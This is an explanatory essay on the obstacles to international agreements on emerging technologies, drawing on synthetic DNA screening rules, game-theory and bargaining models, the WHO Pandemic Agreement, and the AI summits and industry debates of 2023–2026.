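# Why the world finds it hard to act together on emerging technologies, and the case for smaller agreements

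## What it takes for the world to act together on a technology

Global governance is the set of rules, bodies and practices through which states and others manage a shared problem without a world government. Much of it developed in response to machines. Patrick's *Technological Change and the Frontiers of Global Governance* recounts that the United States alone had 144 local time zones in the mid-nineteenth century, and that the railways' need for common timetables brought the major countries to Washington to agree on a standard system. Emerging technologies, meaning those whose effects, uses and owners are still changing quickly, also require governments to coordinate, but with less time and a less settled understanding of what they are regulating. Artificial intelligence is the most prominent of them today. Biotechnology is another, and one of its smaller problems, the sale of made-to-order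 DNA, shows what common action requires.

The strongest instrument open to states is a treaty (also called a convention or protocol), a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. Joining usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which records its intention to join and obliges it in the meantime to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state later ratifies the treaty, formally accepting its obligations, generally after its legislature has agreed; in the United States, two thirds of the Senate must vote in favour. Most treaties need a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force, meaning that they start to bind the states that have ratified them. For example, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. States negotiated it in 1980,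 and it entered into force in 1983, six months after the twentieth ratification.

Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and standards that states endorse without legal obligation. Governments can agree on it faster than on binding law, but they can also ignore it with few consequences.

Sovereignty underlies both, in the narrow sense that no treaty binds a state without its consent. No legislature stands above governments, and no police force can make them keep their commitments. Some customary rules do bind states that never signed anything, and the UN Security Council can issue binding orders, though only because states accepted that power when they joined the UN. Custom has had no time to form around a new technology, so binding rules for it depend almost entirely on consent.

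Critics often dismiss proposals for common action as infeasible, which can mean three different things. The action may be technically impossible because nobody yet has an instrument to do the measuring or checking. It may be possible but unattractive because some of the states whose participation matters would be worse off, or think they would. Or a government may want the agreement but fail to get it approved at home by a parliament, a finance ministry or a coalition partner. The remedies are, respectively, research, better terms and domestic persuasion. None of these obstacles is permanent, so a proposal that is infeasible one year may become feasible later.

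### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA online from suppliers that build it from a sequence the customer sends. The service is dual-use because it supports vaccine research but could also help someone recreate a dangerous pathogen. In 2002, researchers showed that such recreation was possible by synthesising poliovirus chemically. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first efforts at prevention to that event. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

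Suppliers screen orders before shipping them. As ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes it, the supplier compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, looks into who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. This is modest for an international proposal, since it bans no research and needs no new world body. But it requires somebody to make a series of decisions, and most of them are open to dispute.

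The first is which sequences count as dangerous. Under a framework that the White House issued in 2024, a sequence was "of concern" if its closest match in the databases belonged to an agent on a US control list, unless an identical stretch also occurred in an unregulated organism. For international orders, the relevant list was instead the Commerce Control List used for exports, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so one government was already using two definitions. Other governments and suppliers have their own. At a workshop in Bengaluru in February 2026, IndiaBioscience reported, scientists and officials were still discussing who decides which sequences should never be made. Lists also go out of date. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that comparison with known pathogens becomes less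 reliable once AI tools can redesign a sequence while keeping its harmful function.

Screening also needs a minimum sequence length. The 2024 framework started at 200 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) and planned to go down to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A lower threshold catches more, but short sequences are also more likely to match something harmless by chance, and each false alarm takes staff time. Any threshold leaves shorter sequences unscreened, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, worries that a determined buyer could spread short orders over several suppliers.

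The United States replaced the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026 with a national policy that settles some of these questions, at least for part of the market. The fullest account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. The requirements arrive in phases and take full effect in October 2027.

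The rule is enforced through federal funding, so it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States receives no federal money. The rule also does not require owners to replace benchtop machines already in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes in 王's report that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins and buy-backs but does not require them to.

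Who pays for screening and who inspects it are linked. Suppliers pay for screening and lose the revenue from orders they turn away. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will handle inspection. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences, and test both suppliers and software with mock orders. Previously, suppliers attested to their own good conduct. An offender can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and in 王's report, Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the money will come in time.

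The United States cannot compel a DNA supplier in Shenzhen to screen an order from Jakarta, but it can set conditions for selling to American buyers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) puts those buyers' share of world purchases at some 30–40%. It estimates that a domestic requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to Americans. That estimate assumes a rule for the whole US market, but the policy Washington adopted covers only the federally funded part, so its reach must be smaller. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%. China has no national screening rule, though large Chinese firms such as BGI have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen.

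Elsewhere, most measures are still proposals in late 2026, including a bill in New Zealand. The European Commission proposed a binding rule in December 2025 as part of its *European Biotech Act* (2025), arguing that divergent or absent national rules raise costs and weaken prevention. The rule would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU. Member states would carry out audits, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Progress has been slow. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, written some time after the Commission published its supporting analysis in May 2026, reports that the main regulation was still waiting for translation and formal scrutiny. Member states have since agreed a position on a companion directive covering modified microbes and organ processing, according to The Brussels Times'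 *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*. The United Kingdom has had *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, from its science and technology ministry, DSIT, since October 2024, but compliance is voluntary.

ISO 20688-2:2024 is the first technical standard that countries negotiated globally for screening nucleic acid synthesis orders. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) stress in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that the standard does not require countries to adopt it. There is no treaty on the subject.

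The case also shows that feasibility changes unevenly. Screening has become more feasible technically, since the 50-nucleotide threshold that in 2024 was planned for later is now the American starting point, although AI-designed sequences make screening harder. Political attention in the US has also grown. Mehta and Hopkins count 3 federal actions on the subject between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, but most of the 18 are reports, letters and bills rather than laws. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes the most important of them, S. 3741, which would make screening compulsory for all gene synthesis suppliers. In November, NTI was still urging Congress to merge it with a House bill and pass the result.

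Domestic approval can fail for reasons that have little to do with the action itself. New Zealand's bill, which includes the screening rules, has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. In Austria, a parliamentary committee debated the EU proposal in October 2026, and members from every party broadly welcomed its aims. According to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026), one of them also cited a joint statement by the country's federal states, which object that the regulation would move yet more powers to the Commission. Better screening software would not resolve that objection, because it concerns who should decide.

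### Six stages from concern to a working rule

Synthetic DNA is one case, but the steps it has to pass through recur with most technologies.

1. Shared concern: enough of the governments that matter regard the same thing as a problem worth acting on.
2. A chosen action: out of the many things they could do, they settle on one.
3. Agreed terms: they fix the details, such as thresholds, lists, costs and penalties.
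4. Participation: the states (and through them the companies) whose conduct matters actually join.
5. Compliance: those that joined do what they promised.
6. Revision: the parties change the rule when the technology, or what they know about it, changes.

DNA screening has gone furthest on the first two. In June 2026 the heads of leading AI companies, AI sceptics and prominent life scientists signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening. GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* presents this as a rare point of consensus. However, the signatories addressed US lawmakers, and agreement among American experts doesn't mean that governments agree. Terms also still differ. Zakaria and colleagues find that regulators and suppliers use different lists, length thresholds and rules for escalating a suspicious order, so the same order can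 be treated differently.

Participation in screening looks low. Of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only 69 have screening that can be identified from public information. This count probably understates how much screening happens, because a firm may screen without advertising it and because the largest suppliers, which handle far more orders than small firms, commonly screen. Even so, it is far below the goal that Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) restate in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for the funder Sentinel Bio, which is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Screening is often missing for reasons other than active opposition. Interviews in 15 African countries found that researchers met little or no screening from their suppliers, largely because few governments there have clear rules on DNA synthesis.

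The evidence on compliance is more troubling. Zakaria and colleagues report a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test, all of which had promised to screen. The test took place under the voluntary regime, so we can't infer from it how inspected suppliers would behave, but it does show that suppliers can promise to screen and still ship such orders when nobody checks. As for revision, the new US policy calls for a review at least every four years, while NTI would prefer one every two years for the rules it wants from Congress. The European proposal includes an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

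A simple sum shows why a sequence of steps that each look manageable can still fail. Suppose every stage has an 80% chance of success. The chance that all six succeed is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, so that success at one tells us nothing about the next.

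In practice the stages are linked, which can raise or lower the chance of getting through all six. For example, the general political climate might affect every stage, giving each a 95% chance of success in the half of cases where it is good and a 65% chance in the half where it is bad. The average for any single stage is still 80%, but the chance of getting through all six is now about 74% in the good climate and 8% in the bad one, which averages to 41%. If one common factor decided everything, the stages would succeed or fail together, and the overall chance would be 80%.

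Success at one stage can also make another less likely, which lowers the overall chance. If strict terms deter some of the states that matter, so that success at the third stage cuts the chance of participation to 50%, the overall chance falls to about 16%. Governments can also try again after a failure, which this calculation leaves out. Two independent attempts at each stage would raise the chance of passing it to 96%, and the chance of completing all six to 78%.

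### Four situations that states can be in

A supplier that ships a dangerous sequence collects the price, while the risk falls on people who had no part in the sale. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. A related idea is the public good, a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. A lower risk of a man-made epidemic is a public good because it protects countries whether or not they paid for it. Zakaria and colleagues cite cost-benefit studies for the UK and the EU that favour screening for society as a whole, but an individual supplier bears the costs and receives only a small part of the benefit.

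Whether this prevents cooperation depends on what each party would prefer to do, given what the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, shows the possibilities in small tables. In the tables below, state A chooses a row and state B chooses a column. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better, and only their ranking matters.

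In a pure coordination problem, the parties want to do the same thing and do not care which option they choose. For instance, two governments that want to exchange reports of suspicious orders need a common format.

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format Y | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once two parties have picked a format, neither gains by departing from it, so the agreement needs no inspectors or penalties. Soft law is enough, and a published standard may be all they need.

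Coordination is harder when preferences conflict. Both governments still prefer a common rule to none, but each wants the common rule to be its own. For example, they may need a single list of dangerous sequences when each has already written its laws and software around a national one.

| | B adopts A's list | B adopts B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts A's list | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts B's list | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

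Both sides would keep to either common list once they had adopted it. Before then, each has a reason to hold out for the list it prefers. The political scientist James Fearon built a model of international bargaining around the resulting delay. The same problem arose with standard time. Every country gained from a common meridian, but France abstained when the Washington conference chose Greenwich in 1884, and kept Paris time until 1911.

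When people say that cooperation is hard, they most often have the prisoners' dilemma in mind. Each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Gammack describes suppliers who face this dilemma because screening costs money and delays orders, and a competitor that skips it may win the sale. A government worried about its own biotechnology industry can reason the same way.

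| | B requires screening | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A requires screening | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B requires screening, A gets 4 by abstaining and 3 by joining in. If B does not, A gets 2 by abstaining and 1 by acting alone. Abstaining is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both abstain and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both required screening. A state that gets the 4 is free-riding, which means it benefits from others' restraint or effort without contributing. An agreement can help only if something makes breaking it unattractive. The economist Scott Barrett has modelled how many states will stay in a treaty when no higher authority can do that.

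A third party can change the payoffs, though. Suppose a large market bars suppliers from any country that does not require screening, and that this lowers such a country's payoff by 2 points.

| | B requires screening | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A requires screening | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A does not | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each side is now better off requiring screening whatever the other does, so the dilemma is gone. This is why the United States uses market access. The weakness of the November policy is that a supplier that sells only to private customers loses nothing by failing to qualify, so the earlier table still applies to that supplier.

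In deadlock, as in the prisoners' dilemma, nobody cooperates, but in deadlock the parties prefer this to mutual cooperation. For example, two governments that both run secret biological defence programmes might each rather have no inspections than open their own laboratories in return for inspecting the other's.

| | B accepts inspection | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts inspection | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
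| A refuses | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both refuse and get 3, which is more than the 2 they would get from mutual inspection. A treaty requiring inspection would therefore leave both worse off. Observers will find it hard to tell which of the two tables applies, because governments in deadlock may still say in public that they would cooperate if they could trust the other side. The distinction matters because monitoring and penalties can get states out of a prisoners' dilemma, but in a deadlock there is nothing to enforce until one of the governments wants something different.

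## Agreeing that action is needed and agreeing on the action

Governments can share a concern without having settled anything that would oblige them to act. Agreement on a problem can cover five things: the concern (something is dangerous), the diagnosis (why it is dangerous), the goal (what should happen instead), the instrument (the rule, body or programme that should bring it about) and the division of burdens (who pays, who gives something up, and who gets what in return).

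After Covid-19, almost every government agreed that another pandemic would be a disaster. But a government that blames slow sharing of virus samples will want laboratories to share them faster, while one whose citizens waited a long time for vaccines will want a guaranteed share of production. Both can sincerely sign a statement in favour of preparedness. They find out how much they disagree when somebody proposes that manufacturers set aside doses for countries that cannot pay full price.

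States can usually affirm a concern or a goal without giving up much. Agreeing on the policy instrument and how to divide the burden is harder, because states then have something to lose and there is nearly always more than one reasonable option.

### Bargaining comes before enforcement

Political scientists long treated product standards as a coordination problem and arms control as a prisoners' dilemma. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that this sorting is misleading because most international problems involve both. States can write a treaty on arms, trade or the environment in many ways, and they have to choose one before anyone can cheat on it. This is a bargaining problem, because several possible agreements would leave every party better off but the parties rank them differently. An enforcement problem usually follows, because a party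 can gain by breaking an agreement even if it prefers that agreement to none.

In his model, two states first bargain over two possible agreements that they rank differently. Each decides how long to hold out for the one it prefers, and both lose out for as long as they have no agreement. The state that gives way first accepts the agreement the other prefers. Economists call this a war of attrition. The states then play a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which cooperation ends for good if either catches the other cheating.

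In this second phase a state keeps its word if what it would lose later outweighs what it can gain before the other side reacts. In the model, that is the case when

r × Δ ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − z)),

where r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ is the time the other side needs to detect and answer a violation, a is the yearly gain from cheating, c is the yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed, and z is what the agreement pays the state each year. For illustration, let a = 2, c = 1 and z = 0.5. The right-hand side is then ln 2, or about 0.69. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the state complies if the other side can react within about seven years. With a rate of 20%, the limit falls to three and a half years. If the discount rate stays at 10% but the agreement pays the state only 0.2 a year, the limit is about five years, so lopsided agreements are harder to sustain.

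Fearon agrees with the older view that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, but he adds that a long future also makes the bargaining harder. If an agreement will last for decades, better terms bring decades of extra benefit, while another year of delay matters comparatively little. Both sides then have reason to hold out. In one of his examples, leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest outcome the model allows, they wait one year on average and have about a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. Putting a discount rate of 2% into the same formula gives an average wait of five years and an 18% chance of agreement in the first year.

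### How long it pays to hold out

A simpler example shows how large the incentive can be. Agreement A pays the first state 3 a year and the second state 2. Agreement B pays them 2 and 3. Having no agreement pays both of them 0. Whichever agreement they choose will be useful until T years from now. If the first state accepts B today, it receives 2T in total. If it holds out for D years and then gets A, it receives 3(T − D). Holding out pays if

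3(T − D) > 2T, which means D < T/3.

When T is 30, the first state gains from holding out if it wins in less than ten years. When T is 3, it must win in less than one year. The same calculation applies to the second state and B, so both may hold out at once, and both lose benefits during the delay. Suppose the second state gives way after ten years. The first state then collects 3 a year for 20 years, or 60, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. The second collects 40. Their combined total is 100, compared with 150 if they had agreed on either option immediately.

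The example is simplified in two ways, both of which exaggerate the case for holding out. First, it treats a benefit in thirty years as equal to one today. With a discount rate of 5%, the ten-year limit on the delay falls to about six. Second, it assumes that the state holding out is certain to win. If the state has only an even chance, and otherwise settles for B after the same delay, its expected payoff is 2.5(T − D), and holding out is worthwhile only if D is below T/5. That is six years when T is 30 and about seven months when T is 3.

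States should therefore find it easier to agree on a short-lived or easily renegotiated agreement than on a permanent one. But a short agreement also gives each party less to lose by cheating. And governments will fight over a temporary rule as though it were permanent if they expect it to become the template for a permanent one.

### How well the model fits past negotiations

Trade talks fit this pattern well. Fearon finds that in the last three rounds under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, negotiators stalled over who would make the final concessions, while worries about cheating mattered much less. Their self-imposed deadlines had little effect. They reached agreement in the Kennedy Round in May 1967, shortly before the American side's negotiating authority from Congress was due to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, the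 United States and the European Community let even congressional deadlines pass while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies.

Fearon's reading of the early Cold War is more open to dispute. Fearon thinks Washington was holding out for better terms in the wider contest, although the arms talks alone might suggest deadlock, meaning that it preferred an arms race to any agreement. He cites a 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, who argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He also accepts the usual explanation, that there was no serious arms control in the 1950s partly because neither side could check the other's compliance.

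A slow negotiation is not necessarily a war of attrition. States don't bargain seriously when they expect that no agreement would hold, so a study of only serious negotiations will include few cases in which cheating was the obstacle. The model also allows just two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can often split the difference. Standard models with a full range of offers predict agreement almost at once if each side knows exactly what the other would accept. If the sides are unsure, long delays are possible in some versions of the theory. Talks can also drag on because the subject is complicated, scientists disagree, or leaders need time to build a coalition at home.

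### Power and the choice of terms

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), a study of radio, satellites and telecommunications, Stephen Krasner argued that states often readily saw that they would gain from common rules but disagreed about which rules to adopt. The more powerful states usually got the rules they wanted. They could use their power to decide who took part, set the order of moves, or change what the other side stood to gain or lose. Fearon's model partly supports this argument, since it shows that when neither state knows how much the other needs an agreement, the state that suffers less without one holds out longer and tends to get its preferred terms.

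The 1884 meridian conference in Washington is a mild example. The British observatory at Greenwich was the obvious candidate for the common meridian. Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer and delegate, presented figures showing that ships with 72% of the world's tonnage already navigated from Greenwich, against 8% for Paris. American railways had also based their new time zones on Greenwich the year before. The French delegates asked for a neutral meridian. The conference rejected this by 21 votes to 3 and then chose Greenwich by 22 votes to 1, with France and Brazil abstaining.

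Britain did not need to threaten anybody, because it could manage well without an agreement and the other countries would have had to redraw their charts for any neutral line. But the conference could only make recommendations, so France did not have to comply after losing the vote. France changed its law only in 1911, when it defined legal time as Paris time minus 9 minutes and 21 seconds. This is Greenwich time, though the law did not mention Greenwich. The delay did limited harm because the system was still useful to other countries even if one country's clocks differed. A country's absence from an agreement matters much more if an outbreak starts there or if it builds the most capable AI systems.

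### The Pandemic Agreement

On 20 May 2025, member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as the first of its kind. To reach it, they put off deciding how countries will share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and what vaccines, tests and treatments they will get in return. This is the main exchange between the parties, and an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing is supposed to settle it.

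The agreement already contains the outline of a deal. Gazeta News' *ONU aprova declaração por mais cooperação entre países* (2026) explains that in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO rapid access to 20% of their production as it is made. The WHO would distribute it according to risk and need. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, reports that at least 10% would be donated and the rest provided at affordable prices. But the annex still has to define who counts as a participating manufacturer, so the amount of production the 20% would apply to is unknown.

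Negotiators missed the annex's original deadline of May 2026 and extended it to May 2027. Their ninth formal round ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed the new deadline. Three more rounds will follow between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), which also reports progress on both access and benefits. States cannot ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), so it does not yet bind any of the governments that adopted it a year and a half ago.

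Countries share the concern, and in October the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration that called for the talks to be concluded urgently. They disagree over what each side must hand over and how binding those obligations should be. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round raised the subject of contracts. The African Group wants states or regional hubs to keep control of their samples and data. Before receiving any, a manufacturer would have to sign an access agreement with the country or hub and a benefit-sharing agreement with the WHO. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* also reports this proposal, and adds that Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries that wants more equal terms, said they did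 not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

The talks fit Fearon's account in one respect. The annex would govern relations for decades, so its terms are worth a long argument. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that a few delegations saw "no reason for Parties to rush, given the stakes involved". In Fearon's model, high stakes make states slow to agree. Delay also does no visible harm until an outbreak begins. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has tried to add urgency by telling delegates that their real deadline is the next pandemic, but nobody knows when that will come, and negotiators have already seen that they can move the official deadline.

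The case also shows how bargaining and enforcement can overlap. A country hands over a sample at the start of an outbreak, but the vaccines come months later, when rich countries want them too. Developing countries doubt that a promise would be kept at that point, so they ask for contracts. The two sides are therefore bargaining partly over how enforceable the deal will be. The delay could instead be due to technical difficulty, since the negotiators also have to define a pathogen with pandemic potential and decide which laboratories and databases may take part. The United States, which has a great deal to offer, is also no longer part of the negotiations, having withdrawn from the WHO in January 2026.

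### Four AI summits

Governments held four large AI summits between 2023 and 2026, and the countries endorsing each summit's text changed with its content. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They resolved to identify shared risks, support scientific research and build risk-based policies at home, and accepted that national approaches might differ, but no government promised to stop or forbid anything.

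At the same summit, a smaller group endorsed a statement about testing AI models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with ten AI companies. China was not among them. The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

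The ministers who met in Seoul went further. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, they agreed to work together on thresholds at which an AI system's risks would count as severe, for instance because it could help somebody build biological or chemical weapons. No other summit came as close to choosing a policy instrument, since a threshold could one day trigger a rule. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU backed the agreement in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. China attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

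The positions reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI and the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Fifty-eight countries signed on the day (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025), and the count later rose to 61. The most concrete results were an observatory for AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI.

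Both powers and Russia endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. Support grew from 88 countries and organisations to 91 within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The full text, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), covers seven themes, from skills to energy efficiency. Under each theme, the endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary charter, platform or set of principles. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes this as a widening of the agenda towards development, which is what many of the new endorsers wanted from AI.

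| Text | Endorsed by | US | China | What the endorsers undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study risks together, make policy separately |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Yes | No | Bring governments and developers together on testing |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Cooperate and hold a dialogue |
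| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | 58 signatories, later 61 | No | Yes | Hold a dialogue and study energy use |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 88 endorsers, later 91 | Yes | Yes | Take note of voluntary initiatives |

The United States and China both supported only two of the six texts, and those two call for very little. China did not join the more specific texts on testing and thresholds. The lists alone do not show whether it objected to the content or to joining a group made up largely of American allies. The Paris text was fairly general and the United States still refused it, which weakens the case for any simple rule that vague wording gets every country to agree.

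The rise from 29 participants to 91 also does not amount to progress towards a common rule. Fearon expected that states which thought no agreement could be enforced would discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign vague commitments for political reasons, or not bargain at all. Seoul's work on thresholds and testing partly fits the first of these. New Delhi looks more like the second, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

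### The 2026 debate on slowing down

Company leaders had a similar exchange in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: companies would take in outside evaluators, the industry would coordinate on how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, posted that "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

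Amodei, Altman and Musk, who sounded most alike, had agreed to different things. Amodei and Altman each accepted an obligation that a company can meet alone and without slowing down, while Musk endorsed an opinion. Coordination on pace, the harder proposal, would need a measure of speed, a limit, and a decision about who slows down first. The executives settled none of these in their reported replies.

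Such a rule would also raise a bargaining problem among the companies, even if all of them wanted to go slower. A leading company would benefit from a freeze that kept every company at its current level. A trailing company would prefer a ceiling on capability, which would let it catch up before the limit applied. Both might prefer either rule to an unrestricted race and still argue for a long time about which to adopt.

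President Trump disagreed that AI needed guardrails, and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Two weeks later he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Like Amodei's first step, it uses outside scrutiny, but unlike that step, it isn't meant to slow AI development. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

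### Whether any deal exists to bargain over

Fearon's model depends on there being at least one possible agreement that all the parties prefer to none. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written after the Paris summit, argues that no such agreement exists for AI. In his view, people who design treaties and institutions for AI treat it as a coordination problem, as if a sufficiently clever proposal could satisfy everyone. He thinks that no large AI power has a meaningful incentive to advance a proposal the others could accept. If he is right, better drafting will not help, because these powers do not want an agreement.

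His case starts with the United States, without which an agreement on frontier AI would mean little. It can use its own laws to change how its companies behave, without other countries' help. The help it does want from them is mostly outside AI regulation, such as manufacturing, military bases and support for its export controls. Verification is a further deterrent, because a checkable agreement might require both the United States and China to reveal facts about their models, computing power and security that they would rather keep secret. Smaller powers have too little leverage to push the two into a deal.

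He adds that governments disagree about how important AI is, and that their views will change before they can finish a treaty. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer legislation. Once AI became politically prominent, heads of government reopened compromises that officials had made.

Much of what has happened since supports him. The United States refused the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi one, which required nothing of it. The emphasis of the summits moved from catastrophic risk to development in under three years, as he would expect when governments' priorities are unstable. In September 2026 Washington did sign an accord, but with American companies, which fits his point that it can act at home if it wants to.

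That same month, however, the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. This is a small counterexample, because both evidently preferred this agreement to none. It does not refute the claim about agreements that require sacrifices, since talking and reporting leave each side free to build what it likes. Leicht does not rule out cooperation altogether, and recommends preparing narrow proposals for when a crisis changes governments' minds.

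Another difficulty with his argument is that missing incentives and hard bargaining can look the same from outside. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has a reason to refuse today's terms even if it would accept better ones later, much as Dulles did in 1955. The way to tell the two apart would be to offer Washington its preferred terms and see whether it still refused. His list of what the United States wants from others also suggests that a wider package might work, in which other countries made concessions on trade or defence in return for American restraint on AI. He doubts that Washington is currently willing to make such exchanges, and so far nothing contradicts him. An election could change that willingness, but it might not remove a real conflict of interest.

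### Agreeing on an action for different reasons

Leicht warns that his narrow proposals will be "incompletely theorised", and that critics will complain about what they leave out. The term comes from *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a 1995 article by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein observed that judges who disagree about the basis of law or morality can still agree on how to decide a case, and on a modest reason for deciding it that way. Leaving the deeper question open lets them reach a result and spares the losing side a defeat on its fundamental beliefs.

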